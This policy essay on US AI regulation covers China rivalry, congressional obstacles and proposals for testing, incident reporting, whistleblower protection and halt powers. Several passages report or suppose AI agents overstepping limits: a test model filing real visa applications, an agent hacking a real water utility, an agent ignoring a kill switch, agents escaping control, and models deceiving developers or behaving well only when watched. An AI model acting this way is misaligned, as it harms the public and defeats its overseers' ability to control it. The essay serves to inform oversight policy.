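Opponents of regulation often argue that restraint would give China the lead. They assume that the leading country in AI will gain a large and lasting advantage, that safety rules would slow American companies, and that China would not slow down in return. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told the Los Angeles Times that the group supported policymakers who want a national framework that boosts employment and wins the race against China. Trump cited competition with China as a reason for cancelling the May signing of his order on frontier models.

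How much of the US lead over China a rule would use up depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis that puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones, and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a similar figure. A 30-day review before release would use up about a seventh of that lead, and possibly less, because the developer could keep training its next model during the review. A six-month halt to training would use up nearly all of it if Chinese companies kept training. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a much stronger argument against a pause than against testing.

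Some precautions also protect America's lead. Security rules for developers might help the United States stay ahead, even if they slow its companies slightly, because an American advantage is worth little if Chinese spies can copy the model weights. China does regulate AI, and since 2023 its authorities have required security assessments for many public chatbots. But the assessments are mostly meant to control political content, so they are weak evidence that China would accept limits on dangerous capabilities.

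The hardest part of the argument to answer is that both governments might prefer joint restraint to a race and still race, because each fears that the other will cheat. Whether they can avoid this depends on whether each can verify what the other is doing, which the talks that began in September have not settled. Mark Beall, the lobbyist who told a House committee that the two countries were also in a race against time, would reply that a system beyond human control endangers everyone, whichever country built it. That danger gives both governments a reason to look for a way to verify restraint, but it doesn't show them how to do it.

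Rivalry with China explains the form of American policy better than its timing. The rivalry was equally intense when Biden demanded reports from developers in 2023 and when Trump created a voluntary review in 2026. It probably helped keep that review short. But it can also lead to government control, since Congress wrote modern export law largely with China in mind and the Commerce Department then used export powers against Anthropic.

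### Elections, committees and bursts of attention

American politics makes it hard to pass a law whose benefits are uncertain and distant. House members face election every two years. If a law prevents an accident in 2030, the people it protected won't know to thank its sponsor, but the companies that pay for the precaution will know who voted for it. Congress did act on deepfakes, whose victims could testify in person.

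Turnover in the White House adds to the problem. Biden's officials were still writing their reporting rule when Trump revoked the order behind it. A developer that dislikes an executive order can reasonably hope to outlast it. An expert body can also disappear after one election, as the Office of Technology Assessment did.

Authority within Congress is divided as well. A bill on frontier models could involve the committees on commerce, the judiciary, homeland security, armed services and intelligence, whose chairs tend to resist giving up jurisdiction. Both chambers then have to pass the same text, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president can veto the result. NDTV Profit notes that this makes it far easier to stop or weaken a bill than to pass one.

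Blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Suppose, for illustration, that a bill must get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then be signed by the president, with an independent 60 percent chance at each of the five steps. Its overall chance is about 8 percent. An opponent who halves the odds at any one step cuts this to 4 percent, while a supporter who makes one step certain raises it only to 13 percent. An interest group can therefore gain a lot from influence over one committee chair, even if it loses most of its election fights.

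These rules explain delay, but they were the same in June 2026 as in 2023. Political scientists have tried to explain why policy in such a system sometimes moves suddenly. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that change becomes likely when officials recognize a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favorable, all at the same time. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described long periods in which a small group of specialists and interests controls a subject, followed by bursts of change when the subject attracts wider attention and other officials get involved.

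Federal AI policy has followed this pattern twice. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Biden had secured voluntary commitments from developers and issued a long executive order, and senators were holding hearings and forums. Attention to long-horizon risk then faded until Mythos. Kingdon's point about ready proposals also fits, because Trump's officials reused ideas from the period they had rejected, such as government testing before release, which had been in Biden's program.

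These theories explain past policy changes better than they predict new ones. Almost any change can look like a burst that followed a shock, and neither theory can be used to predict which shock will matter. A simple version would predict the strongest response to the most harmful incident, which is not what happened in 2026. Explaining that year's response requires a further assumption, that an event moves policy faster when officials already know what to do about it. Officials had long experience of patching software and almost none of containing AI agents.

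The midterms may have changed the incentives that caused the delay. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. The incoming House members include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit that members would now be "much more frightened" of voters than of spending by pro-AI groups. If he is right, the electoral reason for putting off AI laws has weakened, although the 60-vote hurdle and Trump's veto remain.

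### The case that restraint was right

Defenders of restraint think officials were right not to act sooner. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that the predictions of the most worried researchers had already failed. They had expected one system to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind. Instead, he said, several companies had models of similar ability, and competition among them limited how powerful any one could become. He also accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would hurt smaller companies.

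His observation about competition was accurate and is a fair reply to anyone who was sure one company would take over. It is less relevant to misuse or loss of control, because a criminal can misuse a capable model whether one company or five offer one, and companies in a close race may spend less time on testing.

A broader argument for restraint is that early rules are often bad and hard to remove. Biden's computing threshold, for example, might have aged badly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may expose it to regulatory capture instead. On this view, AI regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources. People who want more regulation worry about the same facts and see them as reasons for the government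 to build up its own knowledge first.

Delaying AI adoption also has downsides. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. If the optimists are right, a rule that slows every useful application to prevent a rare disaster could easily do more harm than good.

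*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case for restraint. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, and to spread through the economy over decades, as those did. After each advance in the laboratory, companies still have to build products, and people and institutions have to change how they work, which takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. Society would therefore have time to adapt.

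They also think that safety depends mostly on how people use a model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would put many defenses outside the model, such as better spam filters and more secure software. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one safeguard fails. They do want the government to fund research on risks, monitor how AI fails, and protect whistleblowers.

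The PHP case in 2026 supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Defenders used AI to find serious flaws and had fixes ready before the public announcement, much as the two would recommend. The July attack is harder to reconcile with their argument because it began during a company's own test, where the slow spread of AI products through the economy offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security, such as stricter limits on what the agents could reach, might have stopped the attack. That may be true, but no federal rule required those limits.

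The absence of an AI catastrophe so far gives defenders of the late response only weak support for saying that the delay has done little harm. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2 percent a year (an invented figure), there would still be a 92 percent chance of going four years without one. That record would therefore do almost nothing to distinguish a 2 percent annual risk from no risk. It is better evidence against the few people who expected disaster almost immediately.

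Other critics think Washington was slow to address fraud, discrimination and the treatment of workers, and spent too much time on speculative dangers. The experiments on crowding out give little support to the idea that concern about one kind of harm reduces public concern about the other. Still, the complaint is a useful reminder that a government can act early on one kind of harm and late on another.

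### Which explanations fit both periods

Europe provides a rough comparison. Forecasts of advanced AI were just as uncertain there, and Wei and colleagues note that companies fought the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. The EU still adopted such rules in 2024, so neither uncertainty nor lobbying is enough to prevent legislation. However, European lawmakers already had a general AI bill in progress when ChatGPT appeared and could add to it, while Congress had to start from nothing. Europe also had far fewer frontier developers of its own to protect, so the industry and China explanations may still account for part of the US delay.

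Political structure best explains the long inaction. It explains why no statute passed under either party, why Trump could easily undo Biden's work, and why Congress tends to put AI provisions into defense bills. The same structure helped industry exert influence, since companies needed to block a bill at only one point. Uncertainty gave officials a respectable reason to put off expensive measures.

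Something new must have caused the shift in 2026, most likely Mythos. It demonstrated what had only been forecast and sped up work that the White House had already begun. Voters' hostility to AI may have mattered more by September, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the summer's other events. Limited expertise and rivalry with China affected what the government did, but they don't explain when it acted.

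Ten years after the 2016 council told officials to watch for milestones, the government had a small testing center and no agreed plan. A government that was waiting deliberately would have decided in advance which discoveries should lead to which actions, and paid for people who could recognize those discoveries. Restraint in regulating developers was defensible for much of that decade, and its defenders can point out that officials waited for solid evidence and acted when they got it. The failure to prepare is much harder to defend, because preparing would have cost little and most of the defenders' own arguments supported it.

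## Proposals to improve what the government knows

Most of the inexpensive preparations that officials put off would have given the government better information about advanced AI. They include measuring progress, testing models, collecting reports of accidents, paying for safety research and rehearsing for emergencies. Some would require companies by law to hand over information, but companies that complied could keep building and selling their models. That limit makes these proposals easier to pass than a licensing law, but it also draws the main criticism, that officials could learn of a danger and do nothing about it.

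### Measuring AI progress

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, made an early case for governments to track AI continuously, as they track inflation. They thought governments relied too much on occasional meetings with experts. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who later testified to the House committee on China.

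Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes. In 2019, for example, NIST tested more than 100 facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Developers keep updating their systems, so the results of a single test can go out of date. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests repeated regularly.

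To follow progress in research, they would have governments collect several kinds of data:

- scores on standard tests, and on harder versions of the same tests, which show whether a skill holds up in unfamiliar conditions
- counts of research papers by subject, country and institution
- the computing power, data and money that go into new systems, which can give earlier warning than test scores
- the spread of AI through the economy, and cases of harm

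If data showed AI improving much faster at attacking software than at defending it, a government could move money into defense. An office doing this work in 2025 might have been better prepared for Mythos. But it could also have been surprised, since the Forecasting Research Institute's experts underestimated how quickly models would master long software tasks in 2026.

Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should choose what to measure and keep the main datasets and search tools in-house, while paying universities or companies for specialized work. The officials doing the measuring would work closely with policymakers and build expertise that other agencies could use.

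Working closely with policymakers may not be enough to get a result acted on. The 2016 council also asked for regular reports to senior officials, but no decision depended on them. One remedy is to agree in advance on what counts as serious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a scale of warning levels. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and harm is widespread. A president could require that any finding above a chosen level go to the national security adviser and the director of OSTP within a day, and that they reply in writing within a month. They could still decide to do nothing, but would have to record the decision and their reasons.

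In a footnote to their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments would look only at what an ordinary customer could see. This limit would protect trade secrets but miss models that companies use only internally, a gap that matters more now. *The Closing Window* (2026) drops the limit and calls for mandatory reports on companies' AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with particular attention to the automation of AI research. The aim is for governments to know when to restrain development before anyone builds systems that would need monitoring while they run, such as those that can automate AI research.

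Automation is hard to measure consistently. Anthropic's and METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers differed so much that companies could honestly report very different numbers. A useful rule would have to define the measure, perhaps as the share of research tasks that AI completes without human help. *The Closing Window* also concedes that existing tests often miss important abilities. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is nonetheless adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement to a House bill.

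### Stronger federal testing

CAISI, the federal AI testing center, has $10 million a year, no permanent director and no law establishing it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

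A statute would make the center harder to abolish or redirect, but it would not by itself protect the center's findings. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes a request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress results, while others think the move could bring the center more influence and money. Congress could address the critics' worry by requiring the center to publish summaries and to send full results to the White House and the relevant committees at the same time.

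Evaluators would also need more access than they have now. The refusals that developers train into American models stay in place during the center's tests, so when a model refuses to design a toxin, testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or has only been trained to refuse. Access to a version without that training would let them measure the ability itself. They would still need the finished product to test how easily an attacker can defeat its safeguards.

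Training records could also show whether the model was trained on the test questions, which inflates its score, and whether warning signs had appeared earlier in training. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would have the Energy Department run a testing program and let it demand code, training data and model weights, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would go beyond gathering information by barring developers from releasing a covered model unless they take part in the program.

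Even complete access to a model before its release comes too late for some dangers. Suppose a company finishes training a model on January 1 and plans to release it on July 1, with federal testing from June 1. By the time testing starts, the company may have spent five months using the model to write software and run experiments on its successor. During those months, someone could have stolen the model, or it could have escaped its limits. If the company decided never to release the model, no official would see it.

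The July attack on Hugging Face began inside a company in this way. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the models involved was an advanced internal prototype. A better time to start testing would be when a company first lets a model use tools on the company's network, with further tests as the model gains skills or access.

### Who would hold the secrets, and who would do the checking

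Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, but it does little to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. A government copy of a frontier model's weights would give spies another target.

For most tests, evaluators could avoid this by working on the company's computers and taking away only the results. That doesn't work for secret tests, such as questions about designing nuclear weapons, because the company could see the questions. Those tests would need a secure site where the company loads its model onto isolated machines, federal staff run the tests, and both sides watch the machines being wiped. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories already guard secrets of comparable value, so they are an obvious place for such a site.

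The present system also depends on companies' goodwill, because a developer can withdraw from its testing agreement. Congress could require developers to provide access for testing and still let them decide whether to release their models. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. But even without blocking a product, officials can use test results to warn hospitals to patch their software, decide against buying a model, or tell the developer about a flaw, as the center did with ChatGPT Agent.

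Companies may have the opposite worry, that officials will use what they learn to block a product. After the June export ban on two Anthropic models, a developer could reasonably fear that a candid answer to a federal tester would lead to another such order. Congress could bar agencies from using test results that way, but then they could not block a product over even the most alarming results.

Another objection is that federal testing might duplicate the work of private auditors. The June draft would require the largest developers to be audited twice a year by private organizations that the center certifies, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if companies also hire outside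 evaluators.

One option is for the government to check the auditors' work. A developer that pays an auditor can replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. If an auditor wrongly passed five models and federal staff repeated a random one in five of all audits, the chance that they would recheck at least one of the bad ones is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The government could therefore discourage careless audits while repeating only a fifth of them. It would also remain responsible for tests that need classified information, which most private firms can't run.

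### Following one incident from discovery to warning

Incident reports can reveal dangers that evaluators did not think to test for, and in October 2026 the government began to build a system for collecting them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in charge of designing the process, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

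On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The agencies do not count cases in which an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions as control incidents.

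Hoefer describes a real case in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and over the summer it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them.

A made-up case with higher stakes shows how a full reporting system might work. In it, a developer is training an agent to run a simulated water utility's computers.

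1. **Day 0.** The simulation fails to load. The agent finds a real utility's server online, guesses the password and changes a maintenance schedule. Nobody notices.
2. **Day 30.** An engineer spots the connection in a log. The company stops the training run, cuts off the agent's access, and saves the model and its records so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. It also calls the utility.
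3. **Day 31.** Because a fault in a water system could injure people, the company sends the government a short first report. The June draft allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days otherwise.
4. **Days 31 and 32.** Federal staff sort the report by urgency. They ask whether the agent is still running anywhere, whether it left behind a way to get back in, and whether other developers use the same simulation software. CISA helps the utility, and CAISSI studies the agent.
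5. **Day 33.** The government warns other developers that agents may go looking for a real system when a simulated one fails. The warning leaves out the company's name and anything about how it trains its models.
6. **Day 60.** The company files a full account of the causes. CAISSI adds a failed simulation to its tests for future models.

A fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police on July 18 went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. This was the longest delay in the case, and a rule requiring companies to report incidents within seven days of discovery would not have shortened it. The government could still have waited until October 5 for a report. Such a deadline may also give companies a small reason not to look hard for incidents.

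A reporting law would therefore need minimum standards for detection. The October practices suggest placing "canaries" outside the area where an agent should be working. These are decoys that raise an alarm when the agent touches them (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The TechRadar article adds that the practices address the companies that train agents, so the people an agent harms need guidance and records of their own. Its author runs a security company that could profit from that advice, but in the water example the utility might well have noticed the change before the developer did, and it should have somewhere to report what it noticed.

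### Confidentiality and candor

A full account of an accident is also useful to anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company because, as Hoefer notes, it may record which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time. A House bill by Nathaniel Moran of Texas would protect sensitive information in reports but allow the Commerce Department to share the reports with law enforcement where appropriate, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Under such a rule, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to report as little as the law allowed.

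Aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Waiving penalties is easier to justify for a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude than for a company whose AI agent contaminated a town's water. A law could protect reports of near-misses more strongly than reports of actual harm. It could also bar courts from using the report itself as evidence, while letting investigators establish the same facts in other ways.

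Near-misses are worth recording because serious accidents are rare. If each escape has a 1 in 100 chance of harming somebody, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 escapes will harm nobody. In that case, a system that recorded only harm would have no cases to study, while one that also recorded near-misses would have 100. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both as incidents for a similar reason. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reporting mandatory for deaths, disruption of infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near-misses.

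The companies already share some information among themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to exchange details of vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how much they use the arrangement. The arrangement also provides no way to warn organizations outside the forum, such as water utilities.

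The government could afford to read and investigate the reports. The TechRadar article counts more than 80 incidents of unauthorized action during training or testing at the leading developers. If each took one investigator two weeks, three or four people could handle that number in a year. The government might still ignore what it learned, but Moran's bill would make that harder by requiring the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Published reports would also have some effect without any official decision, because insurers could use them to set prices and courts could use them to judge which precautions were reasonable.

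### If the company does not report

Suppose the managers in the water example file nothing because nobody got hurt, and the engineer who found the log disagrees. Federal law protects employees who report certain kinds of lawbreaking, such as securities fraud, and dangers in some industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. An AI engineer who reports something dangerous but legal may have no such protection and may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

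A whistleblower law could let an engineer at an AI company take evidence of a serious danger to a named federal office, forbid the company to retaliate, and make any confidentiality agreement unenforceable against that disclosure. It should protect anyone who reasonably believed the danger existed, even if an investigation later finds none, because an engineer who sees one part of a system can't be certain. Protecting only disclosures to officials or Congress would address most of the concern about trade secrets, but an engineer whose warning they ignored would have no protection for taking it to anyone else.

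Several rival proposals include some protection for whistleblowers. The Great American AI Act draft addresses it (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026), and so does the draft bill that Anthropic gave to members of Congress (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Whistleblowers are especially useful for learning about internal systems, since outsiders can't see those systems and a company may not count the systems' behavior as an incident.

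### Paying for safety research

Better access would help less if evaluators lacked good methods. After three workshops in 2025, the federal testing center reported gaps in how organizations monitor AI systems in use, as well as repeated calls for more guidance (NIST, 2026). Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it is being tested.

The usual economic argument for public funding applies here. A better test for deception would help every developer and the public, so a company that paid for it would get only part of the benefit. A company also has little reason to fund research likely to make its own product look dangerous. Academics can't easily do this research instead, because they often depend on companies for computing power. Hatheway argues that this dependence affects which questions they ask.

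There are several ideas for how to spend the money. Whittlestone and Clark suggested prize competitions to find flaws in widely used systems, and grants large enough for some outside researchers to keep up as experiments get more expensive. The June draft would have the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up shared facilities where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together. In 2024 Schumer and his three Senate colleagues endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on civilian AI research but set no amount for safety.

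Some of this money would pay for work companies would have done anyway. Methods for making a model follow instructions also make it a better product, so developers already invest heavily in them. Grants would add more if they went to work companies have the least reason to do, such as replicating their published safety results or looking for signs of deception in models. Such grants would need to include access to frontier models, since a method that works on a small university model may fail on a much larger one.

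### Planning for loss of control

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) recommends that the government prepare for AI emergencies, including loss of control, with methods from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. People in those fields also prepare for events without knowing when or in what form they will happen. The Trump administration accepted part of this idea in its AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident response plans (quoted in Raunak and Cihon's 2026 slides for a NIST workshop, *AI Incident Management*). NIST now plans to update its guidance and may hold tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary crisis, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

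RAND has already run such exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, held over two months from spring 2025, on a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. They first discussed their options for responding to a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disabled vehicles, robots, and power and water systems. The facilitator then moved the story forward a week and revealed that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computers worldwide.

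In the first half, the players could not choose a response without knowing who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if an AI agent was spreading by itself, they wanted China's immediate help in closing off networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. They did find some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centers and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

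In the second half, players in all four sessions wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted backup systems for essential services and a private channel to Beijing. Players in one session realized they might have no trustworthy way to communicate, because the agents had probably compromised the phone networks. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

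As a group, the players were less senior than the roles they played. Seventeen of the 50 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth session. The third session had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

Exercises like these can show what people would want in a crisis but lack. They don't measure how likely the crisis is, because the designers chose it, or test whether a response would work, because the facilitator decides what happens next. The scenario also shaped the findings, since players asked for a faster way to identify attackers after the designers had withheld the attacker's identity. RAND's donors for this work include Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI risk research, although RAND says donors don't influence its findings.

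Events in 2026 independently supported some of the findings. Attribution was a real problem after the July break-in. Hugging Face disclosed it before knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced its own role five days later. In September the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents much like the one the players had wanted.

RAND has since broadened the series, and by late 2025 its staff had run 52 sessions on nine scenarios, according to Girven. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Smith and colleagues planned to repeat the Robot Insurgency scenario with better tools for identifying the attacker. Comparing groups with and without those tools would be more informative than asking players what they would like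 to have, especially if RAND assigned people to the groups at random.

The government could learn more from drills that test real equipment and telephone numbers. Officials might tell a developer, without warning, that one of its agents appeared to be running on rented servers in three states. They could then time how long it took to reach an engineer who could confirm this, find every copy and shut it down. The drill should include a failed shutdown command, since Tom's Hardware reported that an OpenAI agent kept running after its "kill switch" was triggered and that staff had to stop it by hand. It should also include a cloud company that refuses to disconnect a paying customer, so that officials find out before an emergency whether they have the legal authority to compel it.

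## Proposals to bind developers by law

An official who learned that a model was dangerous would still have few legal ways to act. No federal law requires a frontier developer to publish a safety plan, pass a test or stop a risky training run. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would impose each of these requirements, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among them in early December on which ideas could make it into a final bill. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

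The table lists the main proposals, roughly from lightest to strongest.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Trigger | Enforcement and penalty | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for big companies | Releasing a model; for a halt, imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce, federal and state attorneys general; up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying a halt | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
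| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | For a halt, serious and immediate danger | Civil penalties, amount not announced | Outline, November 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Large models, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | For a halt, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce, through a federal judge | Private draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earn $500 million a year | A serious incident | Homeland Security; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | In House committee |
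| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Releasing a model | Energy Department; at least $1 million a day | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| Liability bills | Developers and operators of AI agents | A hacking incident | Injured parties, in court; damages | Proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers of advanced AI | Development itself | 20 years in prison | Introduced in both chambers, September 2026 |

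### Disclosure and audit

The lightest proposals only require companies to publish information. In March 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require companies to publish information about how they build, train and deploy large models, according to Jacobs' office in *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026).

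The FRONTIER Act goes further. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, after critics attacked their much longer Great American AI Act draft. It has three levels of duty, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it, and must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
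- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years must also hire an independent verification organization that Commerce has licensed.

The auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan, while the verification organization judges whether the plan is good enough and can see unredacted records at any time. The organization has a reason to be strict, because Commerce can revoke its license if models it has verified turn out to be unsafe, unless the organization had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

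The proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. Many people would reject that gamble, especially if they bore the risk and others got the benefits.

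Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Mandatory reporting should push companies to build models that don't try to escape. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer could also end up with a model that tries to escape only when nobody is watching. The government would receive fewer reports in both cases.

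Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. A summary she released on November 19 describes a bill that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, but she had not released the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Her planned rules on recursive self-improvement could cover work that a company does with its own models long before it sells them. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

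On the same day, Jacobs, Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans, incident reports and an outside check on developers' work, and it would let states adopt stronger rules. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs' office describes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", but no general power to order corrections. Without one, an official who found that a company's test agents could reach the open internet might have to choose between fining the company and shutting the model down. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, under which NIST would lead the testing of models.)

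Fines may not be enough to make large companies comply. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* calculates that a fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, or about 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion. It suggests charging 0.1 percent of annual revenue per day where that is higher, which would be $30 million a day for the same company. Publicity and the risk of losing customers would add to the pressure from a fixed fine, though a company hiding something serious might still pay it.

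### Powers to halt a model

A company could follow every disclosure rule and still release a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act therefore includes an emergency power, which would work like this:

1. A verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, that restricts a model's development, release or use inside the company. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
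3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where Commerce must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, so in an emergency Commerce could effectively require a particular fix.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Commerce can act before anyone dies, but *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill's strongest powers apply only to risks this large. After the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, Commerce could have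 halted OpenAI's agents only if it found that they posed a present danger on that scale.

Anthropic's draft bill has a similar threshold but covers fewer kinds of weapon. Commerce would need a federal judge's order to halt a model, and no other agency could seek one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since Commerce blocked two of its models in June without first going to court. Still, requiring a court order is sound, because a judge can act within hours in an emergency and has less reason than a cabinet secretary to punish a company that has quarreled with the president.

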